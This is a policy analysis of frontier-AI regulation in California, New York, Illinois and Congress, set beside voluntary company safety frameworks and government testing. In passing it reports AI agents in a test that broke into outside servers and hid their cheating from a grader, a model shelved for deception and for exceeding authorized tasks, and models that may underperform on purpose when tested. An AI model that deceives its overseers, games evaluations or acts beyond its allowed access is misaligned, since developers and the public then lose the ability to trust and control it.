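But the laws don't set a limit on acceptable risk. A company may publish its assessment when it releases the model, so outsiders aren't guaranteed time to read it first. The company also chooses the content of its framework, and it has a reason to promise little, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test. New York's wording is slightly better on this point because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

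Every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A startup with billions from investors and few customers could therefore train a model as powerful as any on the market and ignore the reporting deadline without risking that penalty. A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare small businesses from paperwork, but a company that can afford a training run of this size isn't the kind of small business that needs sparing.

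### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law is much weaker than the version its legislature first passed in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the original used a threshold of $100 million in training spending to identify large developers, so it would have covered the startup with few customers. The original also barred developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk, but the final version doesn't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. It also moved the start date from 90 days after signing to January 2027, about nine months later.

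New York, unlike California, created an office to run its law. The office, part of the Department of Financial Services, will charge large developers for the cost and write its own rules. It can require more reporting, including information about what happened after an incident, without new legislation. Illinois also charges developers for the cost of administration. Fees don't guarantee that either state can hire people who understand frontier models, but they make the budget for hiring them less dependent on the legislature.

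The Illinois audit has fairly strict rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets whatever access it reasonably needs, including to unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets a redacted copy, which seems unnecessarily cautious because the law already exempts the full report from public records requests.

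The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but does not assess whether the model is safe. Suppose a company's framework commits it to running one weak test of whether the model can help with biological weapons. The company can pass the audit by running that test and publishing the result.

### Would the laws have caught the Hugging Face breach?

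The breach became public more than six months after SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful test of the law's definitions. By late August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had also disclosed a serious failure to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*.

All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it in the same four ways:

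1. Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, which rules out the first and third. The second requires a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The intrusion into 41 servers fell far short of either threshold.

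The fourth definition might apply, since the agents had tried to hide their cheating. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that hiding an answer from a grader isn't the same as subverting a company's controls, and that the episode didn't make a catastrophe much more likely. The question is close, and a law meant to warn the state about AI systems that escape control should answer it.

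The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois wouldn't help here, because companies have to report within 72 hours only if the event counts as an incident. Legislators could fix this by adding a fifth definition that covers any unauthorized entry by a model into someone else's computers, regardless of damage. That would produce more reports, many about minor events, but reports of such near misses are as useful here as in aviation.

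### Evidence of compliance

California's Office of Emergency Services has opened a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and that the copies for legislators and the governor may leave out what a company calls a trade secret. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names. If OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach, the summary might include it as one anonymous incident among several.

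The best-known allegation of a breach came in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model's hacking ability as "High" under its own framework. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

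The company may well have been right about what it meant, but it had a considerable advantage over any accuser because it wrote the rule, decided whether the rule applied and then explained the wording. A developer can also rewrite an awkward passage, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the Midas Project couldn't ask a court to decide.

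Published frameworks reveal real differences between companies. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven developers reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism. It also cites ratings by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. Both groups favor stricter rules, and they graded companies before SB 53 took effect, so their figures are a baseline and don't measure the law's results. Repeating the same ratings in 2027 would be a simple way to find out whether a legal duty improves the documents. It may not, because SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to risk but doesn't require the approach to be good.

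### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants one light national rule that would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development. Its supporters worry that developers will otherwise face a different law in every state. So far the attempts look like this:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
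| July 2025 | White House plan to steer federal funds away from states with "onerous" AI rules | Policy, not a law |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states | Can't repeal a state law by itself |
| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for preemption | A recommendation |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with three years of preemption | Hadn't advanced by September |

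The June draft came from Obernolte and Trahan, and CSIS notes that the draft's section on frontier models uses the same basic parts as the state laws. A lawsuit by the task force could weaken a state law before Congress acts, and by its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's plan of June 2026 as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. A leading developer's support for applying these rules nationwide suggests that they place little burden on it. The states may have found an efficient rule, or one that doesn't change much.

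The worry about fifty different state laws is reasonable in general but fairly weak for these three. They share a threshold, a definition of catastrophe and most of their duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice. A company could meet all three incident deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. California and New York can also let a company satisfy their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal one. Illinois offers the same for its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Preemption would make sense if Congress replaced the state laws with something at least as strong. A three-year ban on state laws with weak federal duties would leave a gap. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in those three years.

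### Is transparency enough?

John Bailey argues in an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that mandatory transparency suits a fast-changing technology. The state laws give this view some support. Legislators don't have to rewrite a duty to publish risk assessments each time developers invent a new test, and the same duty applies to a chatbot and to an agent that works alone for a day. SB 53 took effect less than a year after its introduction, while Europe's high-risk rules had to wait for hundreds of pages of technical standards.

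Critics reply that disclosure alone prevents little. Under SB 53, a developer could announce that its new model is unusually good at attacking power grids and release it the same day. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, but CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it to, and that another company might have decided differently. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* proposes an independent "crash test" of the models themselves, with the federal testing center CAISI and other agencies deciding how much risk is acceptable. According to CSIS, Virginia and Connecticut have passed laws that set up a system for independent verification.

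The critics are right that disclosure does not directly prevent harm, but it can help indirectly. In a negligence case, a judge can use a company's published framework as a starting point for deciding what counts as reasonable care. If the company said it would test for a danger, skipped the test and then hurt somebody, the victim's lawyer can argue negligence much more easily. Disclosure also lets legislators see which precautions some companies already take, so they can require all companies to take them. Neither effect helps much against a disaster that bankrupts the developer or happens before anyone has read the documents.

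The US federal government may already be doing some of the checking in private. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the White House's unpublished testing framework of August 2026 is voluntary "in name only". If so, a secret federal process may be able to stop a release, which the public state laws can't do. A published federal rule with clear criteria would be better than either.

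### Overtaken, or ready to amend?

Critics of anticipatory law can make a strong case from Europe that legislators should have waited until they knew what they were regulating. The Commission worked for years on a proposal about fixed uses of AI, ChatGPT was released partway through, and the EU then postponed the original plan's main duties. An employer buying CV-sorting software in 2026 has spent money preparing for rules that haven't taken effect and could change again.

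Waiting would also have had drawbacks. Because a draft was already before the Parliament in 2022, negotiators could add duties for models to it, and those duties applied less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Having an existing Act also made later changes faster. The original took almost three years to get from the Commission's proposal to the Parliament's vote, while the 2026 amendments took about seven months, even with the ban on nudifiers added. The amendments were faster partly because postponing a duty is easier than creating one. On balance, the European record supports writing a law early, provided that the law sets up an office with the power to adjust the details and doesn't try to list every use in advance.

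The effects of the American laws are harder to judge because the laws are so new. California's law predates the first serious escapes by AI agents, and all three states passed their laws without a disaster to prompt them. But when legislators can easily amend a law, companies can also lobby to weaken it, and most of the changes so far have made the rules weaker. New York cut its penalties by 90% and dropped its ban on dangerous releases, California removed outside evaluation, and Europe delayed its duties for high-risk systems. CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states moving toward its lighter requirements after it passed. Illinois is the main exception because it requires a yearly audit.

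## Whether voluntary commitments fill the gap

Opponents of stricter laws reply that developers can police themselves and act faster than regulators. A company knows its own model months before any regulator sees it. It can rewrite its safety rules in weeks, and it loses customers if its models fail. President Trump told journalists in September 2026, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

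Companies can update voluntary commitments faster than legislatures can amend laws. Four versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026, the last three 27 days apart (Anthropic, 2026). New York amended its frontier AI law once in the same period. But companies can also use this speed to weaken their commitments.

### How a company safety framework works

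A safety framework ties each dangerous capability to a protection, and Anthropic's rule on AI that speeds up AI research has all the usual parts.

Anthropic's commitment starts with a capability threshold. Under the current wording, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic has crossed the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra is a researcher at METR but didn't work on the group's assessment of Anthropic.

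The next step, testing, is difficult here because no single exam measures the speed of research. Anthropic has used set tasks and staff surveys. By August 2026 its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Surveys are also limited, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

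Crossing a threshold should then trigger a safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under version 3.0, crossing the research threshold commits the company to pursue goals on a public roadmap. Anthropic accepts that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

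The company also decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, a group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the reviewers. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing.

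Finally, the company can amend the whole thing.

| Version | Main change | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | One security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Roadmap goals and regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
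| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" means overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Probably looser |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust gets its powers over outside review | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Hard to tell |

The last column is a judgment, and Anthropic would dispute some of it. The company describes the April 2 change as clarifying what it had meant all along. But it settled on the reading that is harder to trigger. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't normally double progress.

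Anthropic had decent reasons for loosening some of its rules. It extended the testing interval after finishing one round three days late, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Perhaps no company could have met the old version, but the timing still weakens confidence in the commitment.

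### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report. In that version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

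The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but misleading, because nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that it already had. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 88 days after the August report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would have grown by about three quarters during those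 88 days.

The threshold covers progress that the company *expects*, so that the rule triggers early. A company with a central estimate just under two, and good reason to think the figure was rising, could have said in August that it expected to meet the threshold. A regulator with the private report might have insisted that it do so. When Anthropic later did, the framework didn't require it to stop anything.

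The plainer statement came in a securities filing, which may also matter. American law lets investors sue over a misleading registration statement but gives no comparable claim to people misled by a voluntary risk report.

Still, outsiders know all this only because Anthropic gave METR access. Lorica notes that METR's staff spoke to roughly 15 employees but didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because readers can't check whether it justifies the redactions.

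Anthropic had even more control over a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because it could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so a clean record of published reviews proves little.

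The August report also tests the claim that companies know their own models. In it, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which led it to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rightly credits the company for revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose. But the gap shows that a company can know more about its models than the regulator does and still not know enough to judge their risks accurately.

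### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic is one of the more forthcoming developers, so its record is weak evidence of how the others behave. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a better test. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

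The signatories, which included the Chinese developer Zhipu, came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, a wider reach than any statute on frontier models has.

Compliance has been patchy. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, but Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI found twelve published frameworks to assess in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They graded each on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using known methods. Companies generally didn't say at what level of capability they would pause development, which was a central part of what they had promised in Seoul.

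Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for an older set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on their 2023 pledges to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, which is probably too low because the scores were based on public information, and a company with good security that disclosed little about it would have scored badly.

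Several signatories also published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. Customers can still learn from a report published after launch, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

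### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026, is the most prominent recent attempt at self-regulation. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Besides Trump, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that each company should establish:

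1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts.

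Banks use a similar structure, and it makes sense. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an alarm. A separate team with the authority to step in might have prevented this failure between the first layer and the second.

But banks also have supervisors who can inspect their books and fine them. The accord creates no government enforcer and no penalty. It also doesn't make a release conditional on the auditor's approval, so a board committee could read an audit that found serious problems and let the launch go ahead the next day, as long as a fix was under way.

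Trump expected the companies to enforce the accord by "policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they can't see each other's internal tests. He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to, so the accord is weak evidence that the industry has accepted new limits. It may still have prompted slower signatories to act, and turning it into law will be easier than drafting a law from scratch.

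### Testing by governments that can't insist

A government laboratory could supply the independence that self-regulation lacks. The American testing center began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kornbluh points out that its budget is about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. The comparison is a little unfair because the FDA oversees thousands of products. But if an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

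Britain's AI Security Institute has far more resources, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says it found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological information from one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards do improve, presumably in part because testers kept breaking them.

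Neither the British nor the American institute can require developers to hand over a model. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly unwilling to give the British institute their newest models. In the United States, the June executive order asks developers for 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run known tests, but leaves little time to develop new ones or check that a fix works.

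The American framework is also secret. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation posted in September, asked Trump to publish it. It makes sense to keep the details of a bioweapons test secret, but much less sense to withhold the rules on who gets tested and what happens if a model fails.

### Two releases that companies held back

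In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its Mythos model to the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave access to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix them before attackers had a similar tool. The public got access to Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards, about two months later.

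Anthropic passed up revenue, and defenders got a head start. By the company's own account, its framework hadn't required the restriction. Executives made the decision based on a capability that the written rules didn't cover well. This supports letting companies use their judgment, and counts somewhat against the idea that published frameworks are what restrain them.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Sam Altman said the next day that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI released a later version,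 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

No law would have stopped the release of GPT-6.1, and OpenAI acted without waiting for a disaster. But businesses wouldn't want a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions near their files, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act. Mythos is better evidence of voluntary restraint because many customers would have paid for the ability that made it dangerous.

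### Why companies keep releasing

Companies are much more often tempted to cut safety testing short. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups were getting just days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. Automation does save time, but testers can't automate the search for a danger that nobody has thought of.

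Anthropic's finances show where the pressure comes from. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It has also committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can pay for this only if sales keep growing quickly, which requires better models.

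If delaying a model by a month cost Anthropic 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose roughly $280 million, while the maximum penalty for a violation of California's law is $1 million. Careful executives may still choose to delay, as Anthropic's did with Mythos, but the financial incentive favors release.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of building AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down. These positions are consistent, but they mean that Anthropic's voluntary policy can't deliver the industry-wide slowdown he says is needed.

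Customers will punish unsafe models if they are the ones who suffer. A bank, for example, will drop a model that leaks its data. But in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported that investigators posing as attackers had got workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in under 12 hours. Most customers will never ask for such a plan, so they have little reason to leave over it. Switching between these four leading products wouldn't help either, because they all had the same fault.

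### What each kind of rule can do

A company can restrict a model because it suspects the model is dangerous. Anthropic restricted Mythos without having to prove to a court that it would cause harm, define in a statute how much hacking ability is too much, or wait for a committee. Companies can also apply one policy in every country at once and show an evaluator trade secrets that they would fight for years to keep from a government. And they can replace a rule that doesn't work a month after trying it, which is useful while nobody knows which tests are reliable.

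Law can bind the companies that didn't volunteer, which matters most for safety because the least careful developer may do the most damage. It also makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, since a developer won't lose customers by spending a month on a test that its rivals must also run. A regulator can demand the unredacted report, and a court can make a company pay its victims. A voluntary policy gives outsiders neither power, and the developer can withdraw it.

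Under the state laws that make frameworks compulsory, the state can punish a company for breaking its commitments, but the company still decides what those commitments are. If OpenAI had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it could have rewritten its standards, published the change with a justification, and then released the model without breaking any of its commitments.

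## Rules that adjust, and releases that wait for review

To make binding rules that can change as quickly as a company's own, legislators can let a public body adjust them without a new vote. They can also require someone outside the company to check each new model before its release. Several American proposals from 2026 do some of both.

### Laws with a built-in way of changing

In a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental regulation, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described "planned adaptation", in which regulators plan from the start to keep gathering evidence about a risk and to revise the rule when the evidence changes. The survey found few programs that did both. *Position*, the study of stalled AI bills, recommends the same approach for AI.

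The Clean Air Act shows how planned adaptation works and how it fails. Since 1977 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from outside scientists. The EPA has tightened its limits on fine particles several times this way. But it did not change its 1978 limit for lead for 30 years. It then made the limit ten times stricter, after campaigners had sued and a court had set a deadline. Five years would also be far too long for frontier AI, since time horizons would double more than 16 times between reviews at the current rate METR reports.

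An agency can act sooner if the statute sets the duty and lets the agency set the threshold, as the EU partly does. The AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill from June 2026, would have the Secretary of Commerce decide by regulation which models and developers it covers, using "capability or other thresholds".

The Commerce Department already adjusts thresholds like this for computer chips. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its leading chip with that speed reduced to below the limit. The department extended the restrictions to cover the A800 in October 2023, which was very quick for a government, but Nvidia had needed only about a month to respond to the original rule. AI developers could design around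 a computation threshold in the same way.

One way to prevent this is to leave numbers out of the definition. A July 2026 bill published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This definition doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper, but a developer can't calculate whether its model is covered. A judge may well have to decide what "high" means because, as Kornbluh notes, the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

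**If-then commitments** are duties that take effect when AI reaches a given capability. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). As in a company's safety framework, a dangerous capability triggers a requirement for safeguards, and the developer must delay if the safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can agree on such a rule, because someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects it to require nothing until then.

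Anthropic used a rule of this kind in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. The weakness of these if-then rules is that a developer may be unable to tell whether the condition is met, either because it has no reliable test for the capability or because the model recognizes the test and deliberately performs worse. A legislature could address this by requiring the safeguards unless the developer shows that the capability is absent, which is roughly how Anthropic treated Opus 4.

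Expiry dates force legislators to look at a law again, but their effect depends on what expires. An American law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time, even though both parties supported it. In the draft that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte published in June 2026, the time limit applies to the override of state AI laws, which would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their powers back. That is better than a permanent override, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the override would make the draft do more harm than good, although he calls the draft the best federal framework proposed up to that point.

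### When the regulator is late

Much of the delay comes after a legislature has voted, while an agency writes the detailed rules. An agency that misses its deadline usually faces no consequences, and the companies waiting for its rules may welcome the delay.

Congress found a way around this for hazardous waste, and Kornbluh wants to copy it for AI. In 1984 Congress gave the EPA a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards for different wastes. If the agency missed the last one, in May 1990, companies would be barred from putting the remaining untreated wastes in landfills. Lawyers called such provisions "hammers". Companies that had benefited from delay now needed the agency to finish, and the EPA issued the last standards on the day they were due. The speed had a downside, though, because a federal court threw out parts of those standards in 1992.

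The same device could work for AI if Congress chose the default carefully. Suppose an agency has six months to write testing standards, and if it misses the deadline, no developer may release a frontier model without a full outside evaluation. Developers would have a strong reason to help the agency finish. If the default instead let developers follow their own frameworks, they would gain from every month of delay. A default that banned all new models probably wouldn't last, because Congress would come under heavy pressure to postpone it.

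### Trials with some rules relaxed

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules, so that both learn what the permanent rules should be. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. Utah created an AI office in 2024 that can make similar arrangements with companies, and one of its first involved a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The office also studied mental health chatbots more widely, and the state passed a law about them in March 2025, less than a year after the office opened.

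A sandbox works for a product with a small group of users and a fairly clear purpose. It is less suited to a frontier model, which has no single purpose and may not stay inside the trial, as Hugging Face discovered. A sandbox can also last so long that the exemption becomes normal practice. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, and with renewals a waiver could last up to ten years.

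### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes handing much of the detailed work of regulation to private companies. The government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum rate for some dangerous failure, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would write the rules, inspect their clients and compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and revoke the license of any that failed. Private regulators can pay salaries that a government can't, and they can replace an outdated test in a week.

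Europe has long used a version of this for medical devices. A manufacturer picks and pays a government-approved private inspector. One of them, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that the company had deceived it, but a manufacturer also has little reason to hire the most skeptical inspector.

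Governments can reduce this problem by assigning the inspectors themselves. The shortage of people who could do the work is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, warns that neither the evaluation methods nor a body of certified assessors exists yet, and that building them will take years. It worries most that Congress could override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, before there are auditors to carry out the audits meant to replace those laws.

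### Whether AI can speed up the agencies

AI might also help regulators work faster. Nick Caputo, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2026 essay that AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and decide, and could make their reasoning easier for outsiders to check. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel replies that agencies have not only too little capacity but also bad incentives, which AI does not fix.

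Broughel's main example is how American agencies make rules. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones, or a court may strike the rule down. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it was a sign that the sender had real knowledge and something at stake. With AI, writing one takes very little effort. Even before AI could do this, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, investigators in New York found. If agencies react by ignoring most comments, people with real knowledge will stop sending them. Broughel also suspects that agencies often decide first and write the reasons afterward, in which case AI would help them write more polished justifications.

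Caputo answers that Congress, courts and the public could use AI too, to check what agencies do. He agrees that this would probably require legal reforms.

Broughel is more convincing about quality, but AI could still help agencies make rules somewhat faster. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, with 14 for analysis and drafting and 10 for consultation, political approval and lawsuits. If AI makes the analysis and drafting four times faster, the rule takes 13.5 months, and it would take 10 even if that work were instant. Faster reading also doesn't help agencies learn facts that developers keep private.

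### Access, vetoes and licenses

Proposals to make releases wait differ mostly in what officials can do once they have seen the model. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed one of the milder versions, the Secure AI Development Act, in July 2026. His office describes it as creating a mandatory testing environment for the most advanced models. But according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, developers would only have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. They wouldn't need the agency's approval or have to fix any problems it found.

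PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would also require developers to hand over their models' weights and would fine them at least $100,000 for each day that an unreported model stayed on sale. That minimum is about 0.05% of what Anthropic earns in a day. Even without the power to block a release, the agency could use its access to warn power companies about a new kind of attack before criminals have the model. But handing over the weights also creates a second copy that thieves could steal.

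On September 29, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would give the government access 45 days before release. Cruz objected, and Warner said he would keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

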